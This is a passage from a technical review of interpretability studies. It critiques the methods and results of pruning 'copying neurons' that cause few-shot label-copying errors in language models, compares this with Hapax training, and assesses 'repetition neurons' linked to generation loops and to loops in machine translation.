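All six targets lead to the same conclusion about the neuron that raises only "2". They lead to different conclusions about the third neuron, which affects which label the model copies but not the total probability of copying. Under the printed formula, this third neuron scores twice as high as the neuron that makes copying more likely.

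With more demonstrations, the absolute value can even give positive scores to neurons that support the true answer. In a four-shot prompt where the copied label is more likely than the true answer and the other three labels are less likely, the target equals the probability of the copied label, plus twice that of the true answer, minus those of the other three labels. A neuron that raises the probability of the true answer by 0.02 then scores +0.04.

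Ali and colleagues do not explain why they take absolute values. In the preprint, they equate two expressions for the score. The first takes the absolute value of the whole prediction shift, and the second takes the absolute value of each separate difference. These expressions are not equal, since for the neuron that raises "3", the first gives −0.05 and the second gives 0.

Keeping the sign of each neuron's score would distinguish neurons that promote copying from neurons that restrain it. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction between neurons that support a task and neurons that hinder it.

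### Normalization over prompts

Min-max normalization removes more information. If a neuron scores 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 on three prompts, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.5. A neuron that scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also averages 0.5, although its effect is a hundred times larger. A neuron that scores −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 gets the same average, although it works against copying on every prompt.

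R measures where a neuron's average score lies between its lowest and highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a positive number or shifting them by a constant doesn't change it. A single extreme prompt can therefore determine the result. For example, a neuron that scores 0 on three prompts and −0.3 on a fourth never promotes copying, but its R is 0.75. It ranks far above a neuron that scores 0 on three prompts and +0.3 on a fourth, which promotes copying on one prompt but has an R of 0.25.

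If a neuron promotes copying equally on every prompt, its highest and lowest scores are the same and the formula divides zero by zero, even though that neuron ought to be the best candidate. If its scores are almost equal, its rank depends on small fluctuations.

Rescaling the scores of different neurons on the same prompt would preserve their relative sizes, so a neuron that scores 0.3 would rank above one that scores 0.003. The 2024 preprint can be read this way because its formula describes the rescaling only as "Normalize", which Ali and colleagues explain as the min-max function. Elsewhere in the preprint they mention normalizing across the samples, which suggests they meant the version they printed in 2026.

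Ali and colleagues' code would settle the matter, but it does not appear to be public. Their entry in the ACL Anthology, the publisher's online archive, includes the paper and a checklist but no software. Dai and colleagues did release their code.

### Cut-off, layer and pruning rate

Ali and colleagues use validation accuracy to choose which layer to prune and what share of its neurons to remove, from 1 to 10 percent in steps of one percentage point. They do not choose the threshold σ directly. They use the scores only to rank neurons within a layer.

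| Pruned layer | Models, with the share of the layer's neurons removed |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-2 Small, Bloom-1.1B and OPT-350M (5% each), Mamba-370M (6%), Mamba-130M (8%) |
| 5 | OPT-125M (5%) |
| 6 | GPT-2 Medium (7%) |
| 11 | Bloom-560M (8%) |
| 14 | OPT-1.3B (7%) |
| 19 | OPT-2.7B (3%) |

In half of these models the best layer was layer 0, presumably the first. The Mamba models are a separate case because they have no attention heads or feed-forward layers, and "neuron" there means a unit of the projection that feeds each block. In the three transformers pruned at layer 0, the neurons cannot be amplifying a label that an induction head has retrieved, because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer and so none has retrieved a label when the first layer's neurons act. The neurons may instead change how the model represents digits, words or separators, and later layers then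 use those representations.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score at least 0.2 times the highest score, and then keep only those that recur across most rewordings of the same fact. They adjust the required share of rewordings until each type of fact has between two and five neurons on average, so they also decide the approximate length of the list in advance. Their cut-off depends on the sizes of the scores, which normalization removed in the copying study, so applying it there would require the raw scores.

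### Testing the target and the normalization

Ali and colleagues tested their choices by changing one at a time. They replaced the prediction shift with the highest probability the model assigns to any token, left out the normalization, or pruned the same percentage of neurons at random. They measured accuracy on two of their tasks, finding antonyms and capitalizing a letter, with one to four demonstrations. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four prompt lengths.

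| Task and model | Unpruned | Full method | Top-token target | No normalization | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, OPT-350M | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Antonyms, GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Antonyms, Bloom | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Upper case, OPT-350M | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Upper case, GPT-2 Small | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
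| Upper case, Bloom | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Ali and colleagues label both Bloom rows as the 560M model, but the antonym results for the unpruned model and the full method are identical to those they list elsewhere for Bloom-1.1B, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

Across all 24 combinations of task, model and prompt length, the full method raises accuracy by 8.0 percentage points on average. The gain is 4.5 points without normalization, 2.6 with the top-token target and 0.2 with random neurons. The full method is never worse than any of these alternatives. These figures support choosing neurons by this method rather than at random, although Ali and colleagues give no margins of error.

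They conclude that the prediction shift is essential. That holds for OPT-350M, where the top-token target yields almost no gain, but not for GPT-2 Small on antonyms. There, either target raises accuracy from 0.10 to 0.29 with two demonstrations and from 0.11 to 0.25 with four. With one or three demonstrations, the prediction shift is ahead by only 0.02. Almost all of the top-token target's average gain comes from the table's row for GPT-2 Small on antonyms.

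Such ties are less surprising if Ali and colleagues used the same scoring prompts for both targets. In that case, the top token was always the copied label, because they had selected the prompts that way, so attributing the top token's probability means attributing the copied label's probability. The two targets should select similar neurons whenever the neurons that raise the copied label don't affect the true answer or the other label.

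Random pruning also helps in one case, raising the accuracy of GPT-2 Small with one demonstration in the upper-case task from 0.24 to 0.34. This is about a third of the gain from the full method, which reaches 0.53. Part of the full method's gain here may therefore come from disturbing the layer in any way. Many random draws would be needed to show how much, but the researchers don't report how many they made.

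The benefit of normalization is hard to explain because normalization discards so much. The neurons with the largest raw scores may matter for many things the model does, so that removing them lowers accuracy elsewhere, while the normalized ranking includes neurons the model can more easily do without. Or the program may normalize differently from the printed formula. Comparing the raw sizes of the neurons in the two lists would help distinguish these explanations. The tests measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the better-performing list contains more neurons that cause copying.

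### Attributing the top-scoring token

In July 2025, between the preprint and publication of the copying study, the same research group used a top-token target as its main method in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025). They looked for neurons behind shortcuts that had helped a model on its training data but harmed it on a particular benchmark. They used multiple-choice tasks without demonstrations, so the prompts contained no worked answers to copy.

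Their target is the highest logit in the model's output, whichever token it belongs to. Each neuron's score is a plain average over ten prompts that keeps the sign and size. They then prune the highest-scoring neurons in one layer, at rates from 5 to 40 percent. They rank the neurons without using correct answers, but use accuracy to choose the layer and the pruning rate.

Logit and probability targets can also give a neuron different scores. A neuron that adds 1 to every logit raises the highest logit by 1 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The 2025 study would credit this neuron, but the copying study would not, whichever token's probability it used as the target.

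The method improved all the models tested. Llama-3.1-8B went from 75.2 to 82.4 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and from 88.9 to 92.1 percent on the SST-2 sentiment task. Qwen2.5-7B went from 42.5 to 52.9 percent on a five-class version of the sentiment task. Random pruning changed the accuracy of these two models and of Mistral-7B by at most 0.04 points on any task.

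These results make it less clear that the prediction shift is essential. A target without any reference to a true answer did poorly in most of the copying tests, but a similar target produced large gains in 2025. Differences between the studies could explain this, including model size, pruning rate and the use of prompts from the final task instead of a proxy. Still, Ali, Katz and colleagues improved accuracy by removing neurons that they had not selected for promoting a wrong answer, so better accuracy after pruning is weak evidence about what the removed neurons did.

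They also compared kinds of scoring prompts. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.3 percent with ten prompts it had answered correctly, 82.4 percent with random prompts and 79.8 percent with prompts it had answered wrongly. On SST-2, correct and random prompts both gave 92.1 percent, while wrongly answered prompts gave 87.5 percent, below the unpruned model's score. They suggest that errors have many causes, so neurons scored on errors are less likely to share a cause.

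The copying study scores neurons only on errors. It is partly protected against this problem because it keeps only errors that match a label and compares the labels with the true answer. But the ten prompts used to score the neurons in the 2025 comparison may also have been used to choose the layer and rate. If so, that choice, as well as the scores, could account for the difference.

Scoring the same neurons on vowel prompts that a model answers correctly would be a more direct test. If a neuron promotes demonstrated labels, it should raise their probabilities on these prompts too, even though the model gives the true answer. If it raises them only when the model makes a mistake, it may be responding to whatever caused the mistake.

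## What pruning the copying neurons changes

Ali and colleagues tested most of their pruned models on 18 small tasks. Seven are algorithmic, such as changing a letter to lower case or picking the first item in a list. Five are linguistic, such as forming plurals and past tenses, and six require knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. For each model, the researchers pruned the same neurons for every task and averaged accuracy over five runs.

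### Accuracy on the 18 tasks

The table shows a range of results, from the largest gains to the largest loss. The Mamba figures come from the 2024 preprint.

| Model and task | Demonstrations | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M, letter to upper case | 1 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| OPT-1.3B, letter to lower case | 2 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Small, next letter | 2 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Bloom-560M, present to past tense | 2 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
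| OPT-2.7B, country to capital | 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 Small, landmark to country | 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| OPT-350M, smallest number in a list | 4 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 Medium, last item in a list | 1 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Testing eight GPT-2, Bloom and OPT models on 18 tasks at four prompt lengths gives 576 comparisons. Accuracy rose after pruning in about 72 percent of them, stayed the same in 23 percent and fell in 5 percent, never by more than 0.04. If pruning made no difference, accuracy would fall about as often as it rose.

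A large gain from pruning can still have little practical value. OPT-1.3B reaches 0.76 on lower case without pruning if it gets a third demonstration, so pruning replaces roughly one demonstration there. On the task of naming the next letter, pruning GPT-2 Small replaces more than two demonstrations, since the unpruned model reaches only 0.46 with four.

The average gains for the same eight models, in percentage points, depend on the kind of task:

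| Tasks | 1-shot | 2-shot | 3-shot | 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Linguistic | 5.8 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Knowledge | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The gains on algorithmic tasks shrink as examples are added, partly because the unpruned models come close to perfect accuracy on some of these tasks with three or four examples. The gains on knowledge tasks are small for any number of examples, probably because pruning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't already contain. GPT-2 Small's accuracy at naming capitals is the same before and after pruning, regardless of the number of examples.

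Pruning might make a model avoid labels it has seen in the prompt's examples, which could have helped it on the vowel prompts. If so, accuracy should fall most on tasks with few possible answers, where the right one has often appeared already. Bloom-560M loses accuracy on two such tasks, naming a figure's religion and a place's continent, in five of eight comparisons. But GPT-2 Small improves on both at every prompt length, so pruning does not make every model avoid these labels.

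Pruning also helped with answers longer than one token. With four demonstrations, Bloom-560M's accuracy at naming the state a national park is in rose from 0.07 to 0.20.

A written description of the task, such as an instruction to convert verbs to the gerund, is a simpler remedy than pruning. In GPT-2 Small, a description raised two-shot accuracy on the linguistic tasks from 0.31 to 0.35, pruning raised it to 0.44, and the two together raised it to 0.45. In Llama-3-8B, a description helped almost as much as pruning, raising accuracy from 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for pruning and 0.90 for both.

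### Llama on broader tests

Ali and colleagues tested three Llama models on ICLEval, a benchmark that covers exact copying from the prompt and learning rules from examples. Pruning raised scores in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.08, and left the last unchanged at 0.94. The largest gain was in Llama-7B's score on statistical rules, from 0.27 to 0.35.

Pruning also improved exact copying. Llama-7B's score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on unstructured text and from 0.33 to 0.38 on structured text. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of copying neurons, that they raise the probability of whatever the prompt contains, because removing such neurons should have made exact copying worse. Either the pruned neurons favour wrong labels in particular, or pruning improves something that both kinds of task need.

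The researchers also tested Llama-2 on two sentiment datasets and Llama-3-8B on object counting (for example, "How many objects does a person with a car and a toaster have?"). The pruned models did better than the unpruned ones and than two published methods, one that gives some examples in the prompt more weight and one that searches for better instructions. On sentiment prompts with balanced labels, the gain from pruning shrank from 1.7 points with two examples to 0.2 points with four or six.

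### Higher accuracy and less copying

Ali and colleagues counted copying errors as well as measuring accuracy, because a change in accuracy doesn't show whether the model copies less. Pruning can raise accuracy by correcting other mistakes, and it could reduce copying without raising accuracy if the model replaces a copied wrong answer with a different wrong answer. On the lower case, gerunds and plurals tasks, most errors made by GPT-2 Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B were copying errors, and pruning reduced both copying errors and total errors.

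They give exact figures for Llama-3-8B on object counting, as a share of all errors:

| | 1-shot | 2-shot | 3-shot | 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 10% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Pruned | 4% | 10% | 12% | 15% |

Accuracy also rose, so the number of copying errors must have fallen by at least 60 percent with one demonstration and by more than a third with two, three or four. This is direct evidence that pruning reduces copying on a task that was not used to choose the neurons.

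It also limits how much of the accuracy gain copying can explain. Suppose that pruning turns some copying errors into right answers and leaves all other errors alone. If the copying share falls from s to s′, the total number of errors is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-s'}$$

With four demonstrations, the ratio is 0.76/0.85, or 0.89. A model that answered half the questions correctly would gain about five points. Any larger gain would have to come from correcting errors unrelated to copying.

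In Ali and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, copying made up 50 percent of errors on two-shot vowel counting but 16 percent on two-shot object counting. These figures don't support their argument that copying errors are about as common on vowel counting as on other tasks, which would make copying a general tendency. It would be more useful to know how many copied answers became right after pruning, how many became a different wrong answer, and how many stayed the same, but the paper doesn't report this.

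### Fine-tuning on vowel counting

Pruning uses labelled vowel prompts, so training a model on them might help just as much. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned three models on vowel counting with several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, then tested them on the linguistic tasks. The table gives two-shot accuracy.

| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-560M | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
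| GPT-2 Small | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Training a model to count vowels evidently does not teach it to form plurals. If the researchers trained on the same prompts they used for pruning, the result is also evidence against the aversion explanation, because this training too would have rewarded the model for avoiding the labels.

But fine-tuning on one narrow task is a weak baseline for judging pruning. A fairer comparison would fine-tune on a mixture of small tasks, with the true answer sometimes among the labels, and test on tasks outside the mixture. Pruning may still help after training on many tasks, since it raised the two-shot accuracy of the instruction-tuned OPT-1.3B from 0.39 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.48 for the base model.

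### Side effects

Removing several percent of a layer's neurons could damage abilities that the small tasks don't measure, so Ali and colleagues first checked perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Pruning the copying neurons raised perplexity by less than 1.5 percent in nine of ten models. In Llama-2-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 6.542 to 6.549. The exception is Llama-3-8B, where it rose 12 percent, from 5.184 to 5.819. That increase is not minimal, although Ali and colleagues describe the degradation as minimal across all models. For comparison, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B is 18 percent higher than that of OPT-2.7B, a model twice its size.

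Pruning the copying neurons changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy by at most 0.3 points in each of four subject areas on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. MMLU is of little use for measuring the effect on the smaller models, because they score around the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The paper reports a gain of 2.1 points in social sciences for GPT-2 Small, but the model's four scores after pruning are nearly the same as the four before it, only in a different order, so the gain may be a clerical error.

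Retrieval matters most for the question of copying, since it is the kind of copying that users want. Ali and colleagues used tasks from the RULER benchmark, in which a model must find stated values in a long text. They ran Llama-3.1-Instruct at six lengths:

| Length in tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
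| Pruned | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 92.1% | 98.2% |

The gap widens steadily with length but is still only half a point at 128K. The model can retrieve information from its prompt almost as well without the pruned neurons. In comparisons of open-ended conversation, GPT-4 Turbo rated the pruned Llama-2 above the unpruned one 51.5 percent of the time, which is close to a tie.

### Task vectors

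Ali and colleagues argue that pruning improves accuracy by helping a model recognize the task. Their evidence comes from task vectors. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduced these as a simple account of in-context learning, in which a model compresses the demonstrations into one vector and then applies it to the new input.

To extract a task vector, researchers run the model on prompts with examples and record its internal vector at the last token, such as the arrow after the final input. They then insert this vector at the same place in a prompt that has a new input and no examples. If the model still turns "cat" into "cats", the vector must have encoded the task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes one version, which uses 100 prompts of 60 examples each, tries each layer in turn and measures accuracy on 100 new inputs. *Task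 Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if it brings accuracy close to that of the prompt with examples and above that of a prompt without them.

Ali and colleagues extracted vectors from pruned and unpruned versions of four models. The tasks were plurals and capitals for OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M, and next letters and antonyms for Bloom-1.1B and GPT-2 Small. They report that vectors from the pruned models gave higher accuracy, and conclude that the removed neurons had interfered with recognizing the task.

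The prompt that receives the vector contains no labels, so any gain must come from something other than copying a label from that prompt. But the vector may still carry traces of particular labels. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. With only one or two demonstrations, such a sum could contain a good deal of information about a specific label, such as "dogs", along with the idea of a plural.

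The paper also doesn't make clear which model received the vectors. If the pruned model both produced and received its own vector, its better accuracy could simply mean that it answers better in general. Inserting each vector into both versions of the model would settle this. If the pruned model's vector also helped the unpruned model, that would be good evidence of better task recognition.

### Induction heads after pruning

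Ali and colleagues then asked whether the pruned neurons are connected to induction heads. They ranked the heads of Llama-2 and Llama-3 by how strongly each behaves like an induction head, and selected the top and bottom 2 percent. They used integrated gradients to measure each head's contribution to the output on 100 prompts from the linguistic tasks.

| Model | Top 2%, unpruned | Top 2%, pruned | Bottom 2%, unpruned | Bottom 2%, pruned |
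|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.110 | 0.113 |
| Llama-3 | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

The paper concludes that pruning leaves induction heads intact and removes neurons that bias the model towards copying regardless of context. The differences are too small to support this. Before pruning, the strongest induction heads contributed only 10 to 12 percent more than the weakest. Pruning raised the strongest heads' contribution by about 6 percent, but in Llama-2 it also raised the weakest heads' contribution by nearly 3 percent. The paper gives no margins of error.

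The direction of the change is also ambiguous. Induction heads copy, so their contributions might fall when copying falls, but the contributions of many heads could rise together if the model became more confident in right answers. Induction heads may also be the wrong heads to measure. The method for ranking them comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, in which Yin and Steinhardt compared 12 models and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on other heads, which compute a representation of the task.

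### Pruned units that see only one token

Ali and colleagues suggest that the pruned neurons form a shortcut that is "triggered under uncertainty". When a model can't work out the rule, these neurons would lead it to repeat something from the prompt. To do this, they would need information about the whole prompt, or at least about how the model's attempt to answer is going. But in five of the ten models with a published pruning layer, that layer is the first, where little of this information exists.

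The two Mamba models are the clearest case. *Mamba* (2023) describes a block that maintains a running state as it processes the text. According to *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024), an input projection first transforms each token's vector separately, a convolution then mixes neighbouring tokens, and the state-space part finally carries information over longer distances.

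The first block's input projection is applied before any information is mixed between tokens, so the value of a pruned unit depends only on the current token. The value is the same for the digit "2" whether that digit is a label in a prompt, a house number or part of a date. It therefore cannot depend on whether there is a label to copy or whether the model is unsure of the answer.

Yet pruning these units had some of the largest effects in the study. Besides the gain on upper case, Ali and colleagues report that Mamba-130M's score at picking the first item in a list from one example rose from 0.39 to 0.72. A unit of this kind can influence copying without detecting when to copy. How strongly the state-space part records each token depends on its input, so removing a unit that responds to capital letters, for example, could weaken the record of a label in the state and leave later blocks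 with less to copy.

The objection is weaker for GPT-2 Small, Bloom-1.1B and OPT-350M, where the pruned neurons are in the first layer. These neurons come after one layer of attention, so they can respond to simple features of the earlier text, such as the presence of other digits. But they come before most of the model's computation on the answer, so they are unlikely to respond to a failure to find the rule. The shortcut explanation remains possible for the five models pruned at later layers. The published list of layers omits the Llama models, including Llama-3-8B, the source of the exact figures on reduced copying.

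The main evidence for a general shortcut is that pruning neurons chosen on one artificial task improves performance on many other tasks, while pruning random neurons does not. Pruning the chosen neurons also reduces copying errors on tasks with different answers. These results show that the method finds neurons with a broad influence on copying. They are consistent with a shortcut that switches on when the model has difficulty with a task, but they fit equally well with units that always make labels more prominent. Only the second explanation is possible in the Mamba models.

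Researchers could locate the influence more precisely by switching off the same Mamba units only at the labels, only at the arrows or only at the final input. If nearly all the benefit came from switching them off at the labels, that would suggest that pruning weakens the model's record of possible answers. If it came from the arrows, the units might instead affect how the model processes the prompt's format.

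### Hapax: training a model without rewarding copying

Pruning removes neurons after training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training, to test whether a model can learn to follow rules from examples without first learning to copy. They call their method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Their paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2026.

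A language model normally learns from its error on every token. Hapax training ignores the error on any token that an induction head could have predicted. If a text contains "Harry Potter" twice, the error on the second "Potter" is ignored because the model could have copied the word that followed the first "Harry". The second "Potter" stays in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Şahin and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which ignored the error on 31.7 percent of the tokens.

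A third model was trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, to check that copying did not fall simply because the Hapax model had fewer tokens to learn from. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7 percent accuracy, the randomly masked model with 93.5 percent, and the Hapax model with 13.3 percent.

They then tested the fully trained models with five demonstrations. Each test had two versions, one in which the demonstrations could include the right answer and one in which they could not.

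| Test | Ordinary training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment, right label left out | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Average of 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Average of 34 tasks, right label left out | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model was much worse at extracting a word from its input, but it was better at past tenses and capitals, and it acquired these abilities at about the same point in training. A model can therefore learn this kind of rule from examples without copying well. The sentiment results also show how much ordinary accuracy can depend on copying, since the ordinary model was right only 2.7 percent of the time when every demonstration had the opposite label.

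Besides removing the reward for copying, the method trains the model to avoid it. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the next token has never followed the current token earlier in the text, so lowering the probability of all earlier continuations always helps. In a prompt with demonstrations, the labels are earlier continuations of the same separator, so a Hapax model has learned to avoid them. This would explain why it does better on sentiment when the right label is absent than when it is present. In line with this, six of the Hapax model's ten most induction-like heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

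Part of Hapax's lead when the right label is missing must come from this aversion, because avoiding the labels then helps on every prompt. But aversion alone cannot produce correct past tenses, so there is still evidence of rule learning. That evidence comes mainly from one pair of models, though two further runs and a test at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy also remained very low on some tasks, such as 2.2 percent on antonyms.

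Hapax supports the assumption behind pruning, that a model can lose much of its tendency to copy and still follow rules, but it does not show that particular neurons are responsible for copying. The side effects suggest that the two methods remove different things. Across 28 tasks that require extracting an answer from the prompt, the Hapax model averaged 30 percent accuracy, compared with 51 percent for the ordinary model. Pruning, by contrast, left retrieval almost intact and improved exact copying on ICLEval. Testing the pruned models with and without the right label among the demonstrations, as Şahin and colleagues did, would show whether pruning reduces the copying of right labels as well as wrong ones.

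Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress copying by acting on attention heads during training. When they penalized the attention pattern typical of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they repeatedly reset the induction heads of a smaller model to random weights, it developed three times as many. Ali and colleagues did not train their models further after pruning, so more training might bring the copying back.

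## Repetition neurons, found by comparing activations

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, scored neurons without the gradients or the correct answer to every prompt that Ali and colleagues needed. They let a model generate text until it started repeating itself, then ranked neurons by how much their activation increased from before the repetition began to after. They call the highest-ranked ones repetition neurons.

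Such loops can occur without demonstrations, so neurons found this way may be unrelated to copying errors. A later study tested these neurons on few-shot prompts.

### Collecting loops

Hiraoka and Inui sampled the first ten tokens of each text at random and generated the rest greedily, always taking the most probable next token. Greedy generation often produces loops. In one example, Gemma-2B lists the features of a home as questions ("The garage? The driveway?") and then repeats "The driveway?" over and over.

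Hiraoka and Inui counted a text as looping if the same sequence of ten tokens appeared three times, at equal intervals, within 100 tokens. The loop begins where the repeated passage starts for the second time, and they required at least 50 tokens on each side of that point. They collected 1,000 such texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and the Japanese LLM-jp-3-1.8B.

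### The score

For each neuron n, they average the activation over the 30 tokens before the loop begins and over the first 30 tokens of the loop, across all 1,000 texts. The score is the difference:

$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{loop}} - \bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

With a window of three tokens instead of 30, a neuron might have activations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 before the loop in one text and 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 inside it, so its average rises from 0.2 to 1.1. In a second text, its average might rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Over these two texts, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.9, so the neuron scores 0.6. A neuron that stays at 3.0 throughout is more active but scores 0.

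The comparison takes little compute because it only requires running the model on the texts. It removes neurons that are always active, but it keeps any neuron that responds to something other than repetition that also changes when a loop starts. For instance, the next token usually becomes easier to predict, so a neuron that tracks the model's certainty could score high. Comparing activations on text that is predictable but doesn't repeat, such as a list of consecutive numbers, would help exclude such neurons.

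The score also does not measure a neuron's effect on the model's output. Hiraoka and Inui define the activation as the output of the activation function. In gated models such as Gemma and Llama, this value is multiplied by a second factor, which can be negative, so a rise in the measured activation can mean a stronger effect in either direction.

Only a small number of neurons in each model scored far above the rest. This could partly reflect scale, since a neuron whose activation ranges from 0 to 10 can score much higher than one that ranges from 0 to 0.1. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) used a measure that doesn't depend on scale, the correlation between each neuron's activation and a repetition score. No neurons stood out in the two protein-generating models it tested, and the paper concludes that repetition is spread across many neurons. The contrast could be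 due to the different measure, the different kind of model, or both.

Hiraoka and Inui then looked at which layers contain the top 0.5 percent of neurons (about 1,475 in Gemma-2B). The last layer has the most in all four models, and the middle layers have a smaller peak. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect a repeating pattern and the last-layer neurons make the model continue it.

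### Switching the neurons off and on

To test whether the neurons cause loops, Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 new looping texts per model and set the neurons' activations to zero from the point where each loop began. This stopped up to about 25 percent of the loops, and up to 35 percent in Gemma-2B with the best settings. In the driveway example, with 600 neurons set to zero, the model generates "The driveway?" once and then writes about what people like and dislike in their homes.

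All 100 texts looped without the intervention, so any disturbance of the model could only lower the number that looped, which makes the comparison with random neurons essential. Zeroing the same number of random neurons stopped fewer loops, which supports the ranking.

Hiraoka and Inui infer that repetition neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem. However, the share of loops that an ablation stops is a poor estimate of the share that the neurons cause. The estimate could be too low if other neurons keep a loop going when these are off, or too high if some loops are so fragile that any change would break them.

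They also tried the reverse, adding 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron from the 51st token on in 100 texts per model that did not loop. More texts looped as they boosted more neurons, and the number rose faster than with random neurons. But boosting random neurons also caused many loops, and Hiraoka and Inui acknowledge that instability in the model's internal vectors probably contributes.

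One example gives better evidence of copying than the counts do. Gemma-2B was generating text about kitchen sinks when the intervention began mid-sentence. It finished that sentence and then repeated one it had generated before the intervention. A model that was merely unstable might instead get stuck on whatever it was generating at the time.

On WikiText-2, zeroing repetition neurons raised perplexity moderately in the three English-language models, though more than zeroing random neurons did. Adding 1.0 to the repetition neurons' activations raised it much more, past 100 with 500 neurons in Gemma-2B and with 800 in Llama-3.2-3B. A model with perplexity that high writes badly in general, so loops at these settings are weak evidence that the neurons have a specific role in repetition.

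In the Japanese model, by contrast, zeroing the repetition neurons raised perplexity substantially, and activating them had little effect. Hiraoka and Inui found these neurons using Japanese text but measured perplexity on English text, so they suggest that repetition neurons may be specific to a language. Measuring perplexity on Japanese text as well would test this.

In Gemma-7B, a larger version of Gemma-2B, the repetition neurons are mainly in the last layer. Zeroing them prevented fewer loops than in the smaller model, but activating them still caused many. Perhaps the larger model has more ways to sustain a loop and can do so without these neurons.

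### Repetition neurons in machine translation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "repetition neurons" in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*. They worked independently of Hiraoka and Inui, at about the same time, and used integrated gradients, as Ali and colleagues did. They studied Llama-2-7B as it translated between English and German and between English and Chinese, given one demonstration.

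Suppose a translation ends "in the garden in the garden in the garden". Wang and colleagues attribute the probability of the second "in the garden" to individual neurons, given the text up to and including the first. They do the same for the first "in the garden", which may belong in the translation. They list the 300 highest-scoring neurons for each, then remove from the second phrase's list any neuron that is also on the first's. This filters out neurons that simply help the model write about gardens. They keep the five highest-scoring neurons that remain.

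They then reasoned that the same neurons should be responsible for repetition in all languages. They kept only neurons that recurred across language pairs, which gave a second set of five, in layers 7 to 16 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 31. Zeroing these five reduced loops in every translation direction. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of translations.

| Direction | Translations | Loops before | Loops after |
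|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 12,444 | 182 | 147 |
| English to German | 3,342 | 47 | 34 |
| Chinese to English | 11,856 | 41 | 31 |
| German to English | 2,745 | 5 | 3 |

The edit barely affected translation quality. But loops were rare, so the biggest relative reduction, 39 percent for German to English, amounts to about two translations. The translations are also not independent, because each source sentence appears five or six times with different demonstrations. Wang and colleagues compared the attention heads they found with random heads, but they don't report comparing these neurons with random neurons.

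The best evidence that the five neurons matter is that the edit reduced loops by 47 to 61 percent on five differently worded English-to-Chinese translation prompts that Wang and colleagues had not used in the search. In Llama-2-13B, though, the same method was unstable. It lowered the rate of loops in two translation directions, left it almost unchanged in a third and raised it by 56 percent in the fourth, where only about 11 translations had looped.

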